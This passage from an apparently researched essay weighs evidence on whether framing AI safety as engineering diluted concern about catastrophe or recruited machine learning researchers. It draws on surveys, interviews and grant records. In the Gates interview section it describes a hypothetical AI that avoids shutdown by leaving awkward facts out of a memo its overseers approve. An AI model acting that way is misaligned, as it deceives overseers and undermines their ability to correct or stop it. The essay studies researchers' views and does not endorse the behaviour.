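This evidence of dilution is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, the smallest group does not contain everything that bears on catastrophe. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put agents whose goals conflict with human preferences, and agents that seize control of their own reward, under "lack of control enforcement", a larger group that also includes the InstructGPT paper. Second, the search rules affect the results. The word "robust" was enough to bring a paper into the search, and statisticians have long worked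 on robustness to bad data. The databases also leave out most preprints and all the online forums where people worried about extinction do much of their writing, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes these researchers as having built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, so a journal search will miss much of their work even if that work is thriving.

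Dilution also implies that catastrophe's share of safety research fell over time, but the review doesn't identify an earlier date when that share was larger. It found that the number of safety papers had grown since 2016, when "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh attribute this partly to the spread of deep learning.

They would not call the result dilution. They think safety engineering for aircraft, medicines and computer networks came first, and that recent talk of extinction has narrowed a broad subject. They feared that the narrow sense would shut out researchers with other motives, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the existential risk against safety measures in general. They added that existential risk still deserves study. The worry about misleading the public is almost exactly the reason Amodei gave for not mentioning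 AGI in every other sentence.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a larger study by the same two researchers, added 1,397 papers to the original 383. The new papers came from the publications of individual researchers and of organisations such as MIRI, Anthropic and OpenAI, up to July 2025. Misspecified systems, a category that includes poor modelling choices and unreliable benchmarks, replaced noise and outliers as the largest group. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the collection with 1,770 papers from the two main conferences on AI ethics, "catastrophic" was among the words that set the safety papers apart. The papers on AI systems that improve themselves, collude with each other, or give a false account of their own reasoning were almost all safety papers. The two rankings are not strictly comparable, because the new study covers later years and uses different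 labels. Still, adding the work of researchers and organisations worried about catastrophe turned up more papers about it.

This study also comes closest to measuring a change. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a program to convert each title and abstract into numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar the papers were year by year. Safety papers were becoming more like the average ethics paper, but ethics papers were not shifting towards safety in the same way. Safety researchers may have been turning to present harms. Alternatively, both groups may have been writing about chatbots or, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest, using AI to polish their prose. A paper on a chatbot that deceives its users could resemble ethics papers more closely and still reflect concern about catastrophe.

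### Two groups that seldom write together

If the engineering framing had turned safety into a general concern for well-behaved software, safety researchers would probably work with people who study bias and fairness. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, checked who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. A language model then removed papers that used these terms but were mainly about something else, leaving 6,442.

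| Terms in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 2,874 | 44.6% |
| Ethics only | 2,959 | 45.9% |
| Both | 609 | 9.5% |

Roytburg and Miller found that, among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics community. Very few people linked the two, and the best-connected 1 per cent of authors appeared on 58 per cent of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. But the division was not clean, because 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both the safety and ethics lists.

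So safety had not merged with ethics, but that is weak evidence of whether the concern about catastrophe was diluted, because Roytburg and Miller used "safety" in two senses. Their introduction describes a field centred on very capable AI, deception and existential risk. Their list of safety terms includes "existential risk" and "power-seeking", but also "explainability", "testing" and "human feedback", and they told the language model to accept work on making chatbots less likely to produce harmful content. A paper on explaining a loan decision and a paper on an AI that resists shutdown could both be counted among the 2,874. If papers on explainability replaced every paper on catastrophe, the share in the table would stay the same.

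The field was still small. Even under this broad definition, papers with only safety terms made up 2.8 per cent of all papers at the twelve conferences. Hendrycks, who wanted breadth to increase the numbers, had hoped for over a third.

### A neutral word with an agenda

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of AI, makes the opposite complaint. In *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023), she wrote that "safety" looks unobjectionable after years of automated systems wrongly denying people state benefits and mistranslating refugees' testimony. But she thought the British government's AI Safety Summit that November focused on an existential risk "hundreds of years from now" rather than on such harms. As she saw it, a small community had brought its own priorities into government under the label of safety.

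Ahmed and four colleagues began studying the AI safety community in spring 2022. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) describes it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The paper examines the community's web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Some competitions offered up to $1 million in prizes, and organisers increasingly attached them to academic computer science conferences, which Ahmed saw as an effort to bring AI safety into the mainstream. She noticed that a growing number of newcomers had no connection with effective altruism or existential risk. But they still had to pass through institutions that people with those concerns had built, and she feared that one set of ideas would crowd out the rest.

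AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) similarly criticises an "illusion of neutrality". Since hardly anyone favours human extinction, a focus on it can seem apolitical while drawing attention away from present harms and from disputes that voters ought to settle. Critch and Krueger partly confirm this, giving "agreeability" as one of two reasons for writing about extinction rather than global catastrophes in general.

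Ahmed gets the timing wrong. The people she describes mostly feared a catastrophe within decades, and Critch and Krueger's report was about the next century. Her team's method also favours its conclusion. They started with the work the field's funders were paying for, and much of that money came from effective altruists, including a large fund that collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022. Starting there will lead to a community preoccupied with extinction, while searching journal databases for the word "robust" will lead to engineers preoccupied with noisy data.

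Both complaints can be true. The word may have taken on a broader meaning in journals and university departments while the older meaning remained dominant among funders, on forums and at a government summit. Ahmed describes something close to what Hendrycks and Woodside had recommended, a large and mixed field in which people who fear catastrophe keep their influence. Hendrycks and Woodside saw that influence as protection against drift, but Ahmed sees a monoculture. A commenter on her article doubted that it would last, and expected the field's character to change fairly quickly as newcomers outnumbered "the old guard".

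### Breadth on purpose

Defenders of the engineering framing can answer that breadth was the aim. Amodei wanted to connect present faults to distant ones, and people who disagreed about the future were invited to sign the Puerto Rico letter. If the plan was to add a much larger group of useful researchers to a small group worried about catastrophe, the worried group's share of the field would fall as the plan succeeded.

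The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a project should count as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether that harm is biased hiring or a war. This broad definition explains why a theoretical paper on power-seeking machines and a technical one on detecting odd inputs belong to the same field. The philosophers also expect adopting it to reduce harm, because people would judge each project on its merits and governments would hear from more kinds of expert. The definition doesn't require funders to treat all harms as equal, so a funder who thinks extinction fairly likely can still rank it first.

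Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering because they think this definition is too narrow. It would leave out Bostrom's arguments about what a superintelligence would want, attempts to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and proposals to license the largest models, since none of these uses an engineer's methods. People who worry about dilution usually object that the engineering framing includes too much, but as a definition it would also exclude some of the work that deals most directly with catastrophe. A sceptical reviewer could then reject such work as not really safety research.

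The evidence that papers on catastrophe make up a low share of safety research is fairly good, at least in peer-reviewed journals up to 2023. There is much less evidence that their total number fell. None of these studies counts papers on catastrophe before and after 2016 by the same rules, and the collection that runs to 2025 contains work on self-improving and deceptive systems that would have been hard to do in 2016, when researchers had no such systems to test. The reply about breadth is a good answer to a complaint about shares, but a weaker one for the foundation with $10 million. The foundation can follow Harding and Kirk-Giannini's advice and judge every project on its merits, but it now has 1,000 papers to read instead of 100.

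## Which arguments do machine learning researchers find persuasive?

People who left extinction out of their AI safety papers were guessing how other researchers would react to it. Amodei expected constant talk of AGI to mislead other researchers, and Hendrycks expected it to alienate them. In 2022 Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, began presenting the arguments to researchers and recording their answers.

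### Ninety-seven conversations

In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers by video call, for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 of them came from a random selection of people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences. The other five came through recommendations.

The invitation described a study of how active researchers saw AI and its future, and did not mention AI safety. In a talk at Stanford, Gates (2022) explained that mentioning the risks of advanced AI might have biased the sample, presumably because people who already cared about the subject would have been more likely to accept. The subject was left out only until the interview began, but the response to the invitation still can't show whether mentioning AI safety puts researchers off. For one batch of interviews, Gates recalled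 a response rate that was usually below 5 per cent, and thought the sample favoured friendly people who liked talking about their work or wanted the payment.

Gates first asked the researchers what they hoped for and feared from AI, and then when, if ever, an AI would be able to run a company as its chief executive. Seventy-three of the 97 said at some point that this would happen. Gates then presented two arguments about such an AI.

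In one argument, designers tell an AI to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. They can't turn everything they care about into a formula, so the AI will fail to do exactly what they intended, which is dangerous. In the other, the AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. This gives it a reason to prevent shutdown, for example by leaving awkward facts out of a memo that humans have to approve.

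| Argument | Accepted it at some point | Never accepted it | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's objective will be wrong | 55 | 40 | 2 |
| The AI will avoid being shut down | 55 | 36 | 6 |

The argument about objectives raises the same problem as the broken vase, on a larger scale, while the shutdown argument is much closer to the fear of losing control. Researchers accepted the two arguments equally often. In the talk, given before the full analysis, Gates recalled people being much less willing to accept the shutdown argument, partly because it implied real danger, but the final counts don't show that difference.

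However, the counts include anyone who agreed even once. At least 18 of the 55 researchers who accepted the argument about objectives also rejected it at another point in the same conversation, and at least 15 of the 55 who accepted the argument about shutdown did the same. Agreement also doesn't show that Gates persuaded anyone, because nobody had recorded the researchers' opinions beforehand, and about three-quarters had already heard of AI safety and 41 per cent of AI alignment.

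Those who rejected the arguments mostly gave engineering reasons. They said that people would solve the problem during normal development, that they would test a system before using it, or that nobody would write such an objective. Some expected human overseers or other AI systems to catch a machine that tried to avoid shutdown. These objections are about how people build software, so a speaker can't answer them just by avoiding the word "extinction". An experiment in which a system passes its tests and then misbehaves would answer them better.

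A researcher's work may also affect which arguments they find plausible. Nearly two-thirds of the computer vision researchers never accepted the argument about objectives, compared with under a third of those in reinforcement learning, who regularly deal with badly chosen rewards. Each group had only about 15 people, though.

Gates also asked some of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested and three already did such work. That share is probably too high, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments or thought AGI impossible. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to know more, or need a specific research question or some incentive. Others said that the problem was not theirs to solve, that they had the wrong skills, or that they wanted to see examples in current systems.

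Accepting the argument about objectives made little difference to researchers' interest in alignment research. Among the 50 people who answered both questions, 32 per cent of those who accepted the argument were interested in alignment research or already doing it, against 31 per cent of those who did not. A list of concrete problems might therefore help to recruit researchers even if it does not convince them of the danger, because it gives those already interested the specific question they lacked.

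### Five months later

At the end of July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Forty-two, or 51 per cent, said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Twelve, or 15 per cent, said it had led them to do something new in their work.

This is good evidence that a frank conversation about advanced AI can hold researchers' interest. 95 per cent of them answered the follow-up email, which they probably would not have done if they had felt misled into spending an hour on science fiction. But they were unusually willing to talk, and Gates was a friendly interviewer who knew the field and could adapt to each person's objections, which a conference speaker can't do as easily.

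The 51 per cent who reported a lasting effect did not necessarily become more worried. Gates asked only whether there had been a lasting effect, so someone who left more confident that the arguments were wrong could truthfully say yes. Researchers who had accepted the argument about objectives were less likely to report a lasting effect (45 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent of everyone else). There was also no comparison group, and some researchers might have changed their minds without an interview. In April and May, companies announced several striking AI systems, including DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions, and Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm.

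Twelve people reported a new action, but none of them were among the 13 who had told Gates they were interested in alignment research. With such small numbers this may be chance, but a researcher's interest at the end of a persuasive conversation seems to be a poor guide to what they will do.

A later series of calls has similar limits. Arkose, a non-profit that tried to involve experienced machine learning professionals in safety research, spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. It reported that 78 per cent said the first call had accelerated their involvement. In an earlier fundraising appeal, it said that only 52 per cent of the people it called had filled in the feedback form and that 79 per cent of those reported an acceleration, or about 41 per cent of everyone called. People who agree to a call about safety research are also likely to have some interest in it already.

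### Eight introductions to AI safety

Later in 2022, Gates and Collin Burns tested written and recorded arguments in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022). They chose authors at random from three major machine learning conferences and had about 28 of them go through eight short essays and talks. The researchers rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table lists the eight from best to worst received. Bowman's ratings were close to Gates's, and Schulman's were close to Russell's.

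| Author | Author's background | Subject | Session in which researchers read or watched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | Machine learning | How AI changes in kind as it grows | 2 |
| Vael Gates | Social science | The case for extinction risk, and the interviews | 6 |
| Sam Bowman | Language processing | Why his colleagues should engage with safety | 1 |
| John Schulman | Machine learning | Common arguments about alignment | 7 |
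| Stuart Russell | Artificial intelligence | Myths about AI's dangers | 1 |
| Paul Christiano | Machine learning | Current alignment research | 5 |
| Ajeya Cotra | Research for a charitable funder | Why alignment could be hard | 4 |
| Joe Carlsmith | Philosophy | Existential risk from AI that seeks power | 3 |

Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical material written for them, usually by other machine learning researchers, to philosophical material. Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith came last with the researchers but were popular with effective altruists. In their written comments, the researchers repeatedly asked to hear from people who worked in AI and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, a focus on existential risk and an emphasis on fear.

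Those comments seem to support two features of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", its technical style and its scant mention of catastrophe. But the readings differed in too many ways to separate the effects of the two. Steinhardt was a respected machine learning researcher who wrote about engineering and barely mentioned existential risk, while Carlsmith was a philosopher who spoke almost entirely about it. If researchers preferred Steinhardt, the reason could have been his style, reputation, subject or some mixture of them. One reader of the study suggested swapping the authors' names on the same texts, since an idea that sounds deep from a famous colleague may sound speculative from a stranger. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but did not expect to have the money or time to test it.

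Gates's talk is the most useful case because it didn't fit the pattern. Gates was not an AI researcher and spent the first 23 minutes arguing that advanced AI might kill everyone. The talk still averaged 5.4 on the question about liking, compared with 5.7 for Steinhardt's posts. Each average had a standard error of about 0.2, so the difference could easily be chance. A reader calculated that a gap at least this large would appear about 29 per cent of the time if the true averages were equal. That calculation assumes different people rated the talk and the posts, but the same people rated both, so a proper test might give a somewhat different answer.

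Gates's talk combined an engineering framing with a plain statement of the risk. Gates introduced the problem with OpenAI's boat going round in circles, then asked what would happen if a much more capable system had the wrong objective and a reason to avoid being shut down. Gates told the audience that this was "not a story about malicious AI" like the Terminator, but one about a machine indifferent to people. This directly addressed the misunderstanding that Amodei had feared. Gates also reported what other machine learning researchers thought, which may have interested this audience more than extinction did.

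Some of the talk's success may have had other causes. The participants knew that Gates was running the study and had not yet paid them, which could have made them kinder. Gates thought this made little difference, because they criticised the talk freely in their comments. They also went through all the material in the same order, so earlier pieces could have affected how they judged later ones.

The ratings measure approval rather than persuasion, and a reader can like an essay because it says nothing controversial. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment was a real field and why people feared catastrophe. Another commenter thought a gentle introduction might lead researchers to think about the subject for themselves and become more open to the frightening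 arguments months later. Gates replied that they had no data on this. They had not asked how much each reading changed anyone's mind.

The study also left out the two best-known examples of the engineering framing, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety". A better experiment would take one of those papers and give each researcher one of two versions that differ only by a paragraph about extinction. If ratings varied as much as they did in this study, the experiment would need about 200 readers per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 points.

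### One article chosen at random

Severin Field (2025) came closer to such an experiment in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which reports on a questionnaire that randomly assigned each participant one of four readings. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. Of the respondents, about two-thirds were academic researchers, a sixth worked in industry, and 9 per cent worked on AI safety.

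The readings were:

- an excerpt from the same Russell essay that Gates and Burns had used;
- a famous warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies;
- a vivid account by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, of where AI might soon lead; and
- a Wired article about preventing the malicious use of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the comparison.

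Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Field found that their answers moved slightly towards concern, but found no statistically significant difference between the readings. Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. One complained that a reading had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", much like the complaints Gates and Burns had heard.

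Random assignment kept people from choosing which article to read, but only 87 got past the reading, or about 22 for each article. Comparing the final answers of two groups that size would reliably reveal only a difference of about one point on the five-point scale, which is a lot to expect from a five-minute excerpt. Measuring each person's change helps somewhat. Field's result rules out a dramatic conversion, and probably a dramatic backlash, but not the modest effects a recruiter would hope for. The articles also differed in author, style and subject, as they had in the earlier study, and none described technical safety problems while leaving out the larger fear.

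The rest of the survey may explain why an excerpt would change so little. Field found two clusters of belief. Some experts saw future AI as a controllable tool, with no goals of its own, that people could turn off if it misbehaved. Others saw it as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. Someone in the first group could accept a technical description of reward hacking as an account of a faulty tool and still see no reason to fear losing control of it.

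Field thought much of the scepticism came from unfamiliarity. Sixty-three per cent of participants knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Fifty-eight per cent knew as little about scalable oversight, even though it was one of the five problems Amodei and colleagues had presented to machine learning researchers in 2016. Among those who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that people could always just turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

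This doesn't show that teaching the concepts would make people worried, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn them, and the safety researchers in the sample were both worried and well read. The relationship was also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for only about 5 per cent of the variation. In Gates's interviews, too, people who had heard of alignment were only a little more likely to accept the argument about objectives.

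Field's participants were more open to the subject than the engineering framing implies. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent thought those risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. People interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer the survey, so these percentages may not hold for the whole field.

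### What researchers mention without a prompt

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, conducted in June and July 2024, of 4,260 people who had recently posted AI papers online. It asked them to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3 per cent named existential risk and 4 per cent named alignment and control. Malicious use came first at about 11 per cent, followed by careless or inappropriate use at 10 per cent and misinformation at 9 per cent.

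O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3 per cent figure as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks. They also criticise surveys that ask researchers for the probability of extinction, for revealing little about researchers' uncertainty and leaving no room for other concerns. In one such survey, half the respondents gave a probability of 5 per cent or more. This is compatible with the 3 per cent figure, because someone who sees a 1-in-20 chance of extinction may still worry more about fake news. A survey's wording can also affect who answers. Thomas Dietterich, who co-wrote the 2015 essay about the speeding car, was invited to take part in the extinction survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he declined after reading the questions because many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

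Leaving out extinction doesn't automatically make the engineering framing match what researchers care about most. Only 4 per cent of researchers were most worried about performance, the category that covered false answers and lack of robustness. Their most common worries were about what people would do with AI, while "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was about accidents. Seventeen of Gates's interviewees had also said that misuse was a bigger problem than a machine with the wrong goals.

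### Technical language or silence?

There is fairly good evidence that researchers prefer technical language. They asked for evidence, rated most pieces by people in their own field more highly, and wanted specific problems that suited their skills. Christiano's low ranking shows that having a technical author isn't enough to make a piece persuasive, but nothing in these studies suggests that researchers prefer philosophical arguments.

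The evidence that researchers prefer arguments that leave out catastrophe is weaker. Some did say that they disliked an emphasis on existential risk, and recruiters should believe them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that existential risk was also the least effective message in a test on 1,063 members of the public. But researchers rated Gates's argument, which openly discusses extinction, almost as highly as Steinhardt's, which barely mentions it, and nearly all the interviewees who had spent up to an hour on the dangers of advanced AI answered another email. None of these studies compared arguments that differed only in whether they mentioned extinction. So far, the results support explaining the danger in technical terms, with evidence, much more than they support leaving out extinction.

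## Did the engineering framing bring in researchers who would not otherwise have joined?

The engineering framing deserves credit only for counterfactual recruits, meaning researchers who work on AI safety and would not have done so without the framing. A researcher who enjoys a technical explanation of AI safety but goes back to other work does not count as a recruit.

Suppose a doctoral student reads "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016 and publishes a paper on reward hacking two years later. "Concrete Problems" may have changed her career, but she may already have been studying game-playing agents that cheat and only learned a new name for the problem. Bostrom's book may have frightened her first, so that "Concrete Problems" only showed her where to start. Or a new laboratory may have offered her a job that happened to be in safety. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing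 her with similar students who never encountered the framing, and nobody seems to have done that. The next best evidence is what she worked on beforehand, what she says changed her mind, and whether she stayed after the funding ended.

### Offers of help

In August 2016, two months after the paper came out, Amodei told Seth Baum in the interview published by Conn that "a number of people" had approached him since he joined OpenAI about wanting to work on these topics. Some were new to machine learning and others had been in the field for a while. The experienced ones are more relevant to this question because they had presumably passed up earlier chances to work on safety.

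Amodei gave no number, though, and the paper was not the only change. He had also just moved to a laboratory whose backers had committed $1 billion, according to its founding announcement (reprinted by the Future of Life Institute, 2015). People who told him they shared his interests may have been hoping for a job. They may also never have acted on those interests. None of the 13 researchers who told Vael Gates they might work on alignment reported doing anything new five months later.

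The paper can't have recruited Amodei and Christiano, who helped to write it and were still OpenAI's whole safety team in July 2017. It can therefore have brought that team at most one recruit in a year, the colleague who was about to join them, even though OpenAI is where one would most expect to find recruits. But the team's small size is poor evidence that the paper failed. Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI was trying to stay small and hire only the people it wanted most, so far more researchers may have wanted to join than it hired. Others could have gone to DeepMind, which also had a safety team, or stayed at their universities.

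### Six hundred people

About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety at 67 organisations in 2025, up from roughly 300 people in 2022. Both figures are rough guesses based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. They probably leave out many of the people the engineering framing was aimed at, such as a professor who spends a third of her time on distributional shift.

The figures for earlier years are less reliable. The estimate for 2015 is about 50 people, but it assumes that every organisation had its present staff from the day it opened. Someone who was around at the time remembered 30 at most. Reaching 600 in ten years means growth of about 28 per cent a year from a start of 50, or about 35 per cent from 30.

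Machine learning as a whole appears to have grown faster than safety research. The number of machine learning papers has roughly doubled every two years, which is about 41 per cent a year. If the engineering framing had been converting established researchers in large numbers, safety's share of the field should have risen, but these figures suggest that it fell. The comparison is loose because it compares numbers of people with numbers of papers. Counts of conference papers don't settle the matter either, because Hendrycks's count for 2021 and Roytburg and Miller's for 2020 to 2025 used different definitions and different conferences.

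The timing also makes it hard to credit a 2016 paper with the field's growth. The number of full-time safety researchers grew slowly until about 2020 and quickly after that. A doctorate takes years, so a student who read the paper in its first summer might well have started work in 2020 or 2021. But the faster growth also coincided with the release of GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, and with hiring by new companies. By 2025 the safety of large language models was one of the three largest areas of technical work, and no such models had existed in 2016. Someone who joined in 2023 to stop chatbots from giving dangerous advice could see why the work mattered without the paper's example of an office-cleaning robot.

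Money is the other obvious rival explanation, but the framing brought in some of that money. In the Future of Life Institute's press release *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Elon Musk explained his 2015 gift of $10 million by pointing to the open letter: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." But Musk had compared developing AI to summoning a demon three months before the letter, so he might have given the money anyway.

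A better example comes from the American government. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) says that, as Open Philanthropy understands it, an official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic research, contacted Stuart Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell then argued for similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. The official might not have contacted him if the letter had been about extinction. If the call did draw in researchers, someone counting them would attribute their joining to the money, although the letter's mild wording deserved some of the credit.

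### Asking people how they got in

In autumn 2020, Open Philanthropy asked about 200 people what had most helped them get into their current work. Most were doing, or interested in, work meant to improve the long-term future, which includes AI safety among other subjects. Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, thought that most of the influences they reported dated from 2015 to 2018, when the engineering framing was new.

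Respondents rated 34 influences that Open Philanthropy had chosen. Organisations received 60 to 70 per cent of the credit, and books, essays and other written works received 20 to 30 per cent. Works by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the moral philosopher Peter Singer did well on every measure of influence that Open Philanthropy used. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote openly about extinction. OpenAI did well on some measures, mainly because it employed some of the respondents.

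Before they saw the list, respondents had also described in their own words what mattered to them. These answers revealed no common influence from effective altruism or its surroundings that Open Philanthropy had overlooked. The closest was Wait But Why, a popular blog, which only a few people named. If a technical paper had drawn in many of the respondents, it might have appeared in these answers. But Open Philanthropy said that about 62 per cent of the 867 answers did not fit any specific person, organisation or work, and a few technical papers could be hidden among them. Open Philanthropy published no comparison between writing about catastrophe and technical papers, so the survey provides no ratio between the two.

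People's memories of what influenced them also depended on how Open Philanthropy asked. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth named an influence in their own words, then ranked something they hadn't mentioned above it when they saw a list. Open Philanthropy came first or second when it was on the list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when respondents answered without one. It was also a major funder of the field and could see who had written each answer.

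The choice of respondents is a more serious problem than their memories. Open Philanthropy invited people it or its advisers already knew and considered promising, and it was looking for people influenced by effective altruism. On average, respondents first heard of such ideas at age 20. A computer vision researcher who took up anomaly detection at 35 because somebody had built a good benchmark would have had almost no chance of being invited. Rose also warned that the survey mostly covered success stories, so it provides little information about people whom Bostrom or Yudkowsky put off.

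The survey is decent evidence that explicit writing about catastrophe recruited people through effective altruism, but it provides almost no evidence about recruitment from mainstream machine learning, where the engineering framing was supposed to work. Measuring that would require asking the same questions of a random sample of researchers who have published safety papers at the main conferences, and no one seems to have done this.

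### Three hundred applications

The 2015 grants come closest to testing the framing on academics. The Future of Life Institute invited proposals for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial", a phrase from its open letter. It had not known how many to expect, "given the short notice and unusual topic", and received about 300, requesting about $100 million in total (Future of Life Institute, 2015). It invited roughly the best quarter to send full proposals and chose 37. These grants totaled $6.5 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

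Several hundred teams could evidently connect their work with safety once funding was available. One recipient, Francesca Rossi, who was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, said the programme filled "a gap" in international funding. If a researcher had long wanted to do the work and lacked only a funder, they joined because of the money rather than the engineering framing.

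Open Philanthropy had added $1,186,000 to the fund. A year and a half into the projects, it considered which of them would have happened anyway. The table uses Open Philanthropy's categories, on the assumption that they don't overlap.

| Projects | Number | Would they have happened without the programme? |
|---|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 | No view given |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Unlikely |
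| Policy and strategy | 6 | Some of them, quite possibly |
| People and groups in effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely, in a similar form |
| Training in rationality, including a summer programme | 2 | No view given |
| Not described | 8 | No view given |

At least nine of the 37 projects, about a quarter, therefore apparently would not have happened without the programme. This is the best available evidence on the question, but Daniel Dewey, who made many of the judgements, had helped to run the programme. He also had little confidence in the judgements because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth.

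A project that would not otherwise have happened also does not show that the researcher joined the field, since a professor can spend three years on something unusual and then go back to the old subject. Many of the grants averaged around $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy estimated was less than the cost of one graduate student, so they were unlikely to change the direction of a whole laboratory. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about proposals that "nominally address" safety while continuing work the researchers would have done anyway. It avoided naming most projects, to protect reputations, and an outsider can seldom tell from a summary whether a project fits that description. Alex Aiken, for example, proposed to write programs that reason about probabilities and to prove them correct, on the grounds that any advanced AI will probably depend on complicated software.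 That work would be useful whether or not AI is dangerous, and someone could just as easily have proposed it for other reasons.

Little is known about what the recipients did after their grants ended. Open Philanthropy wrote its review while the projects were still running, and nobody seems to have published a later one covering all 37. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) describes the institute's next round of ten grants as more narrowly about AGI. At least two of these went to people from the 2015 round. Owain Evans of Oxford had already proposed in 2015 to ask whether an AI could learn all human values, so he probably didn't need to be persuaded to think about the long term. Stefano Ermon of Stanford, by contrast, moved from a project on giving systems such as self-driving cars reasoning methods with guaranteed accuracy to one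 on value alignment, which is the sort of shift the recruiters hoped for. But the institute was still funding both men, so their cases don't show who carries on without a grant.

The unsuccessful applicants would be worth tracing too. About eight of the funded projects had fallen below the funding cutoff until Open Philanthropy offered its money, so they were probably much like the best of the rejected ones. If the researchers behind those eight published much more on safety in 2020 than the applicants who narrowly missed funding, the grants brought people into safety research. But this comparison would measure the effect of the money, not the framing, because all the applicants had answered the same mildly worded call.

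### Some ways in

Thomas Dietterich, another recipient, described his grant as the next step in his field's history. Early AI researchers had worked on problems such as chess, where the program knows everything about its world. From the 1980s they used probabilities to handle things they knew were uncertain. Dietterich wanted systems that could cope with "unknown unknowns", which their designers had not thought of. These systems would notice unexpected changes, rule out unsafe actions before looking for the best one, and turn to people for help.

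This is close to what Amodei and colleagues later called distributional shift, and Dietterich could explain why it mattered without mentioning catastrophe. In a statement printed by Etopia News (2015), he welcomed the grants and complained that press coverage of AI's dangers was misleading. He is a plausible example of a senior academic who gained a new subject from the framing, or at least the money to study one. But he was speaking as a grateful recipient and did not say what he would have worked on otherwise.

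Long Ouyang began by working on the problem of computers taking people too literally. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Long Ouyang*, reports a $99,750 grant for his work on program synthesis, in which the user gives a few examples and the computer writes a program to match. A user who wants a word that starts with the letter "a" might get back just "a". Ouyang planned to use linguistic research on how listeners work out what a speaker means. The Future of Life Institute (2017) called this gap in communication between users and computers one of the central problems in AI safety.

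Scale AI (2022) described the work of a Long Ouyang whose team at OpenAI had built InstructGPT, and said that the team focused particularly on safety. This is very probably the Long Ouyang whom a small grant supported in 2015, since the problem is nearly the same. If so, the grant supported someone who went on to do some of the most widely used alignment research so far. That research might have happened without the grant, though, because by 2022 OpenAI had a good commercial reason to employ anyone who could get GPT-3 to do what customers meant.

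The framing also had admirers who may not have needed recruiting. In a 2018 post, *The Need for ML Safety Researchers*, the blogger jbkjr listed "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" first among examples of excellent work, and argued that machine learning researchers would scoff at philosophers who told them their science was dangerous. jbkjr was responding to a newspaper article about the quarrel over killer robots, and did not say that any paper had changed their plans.

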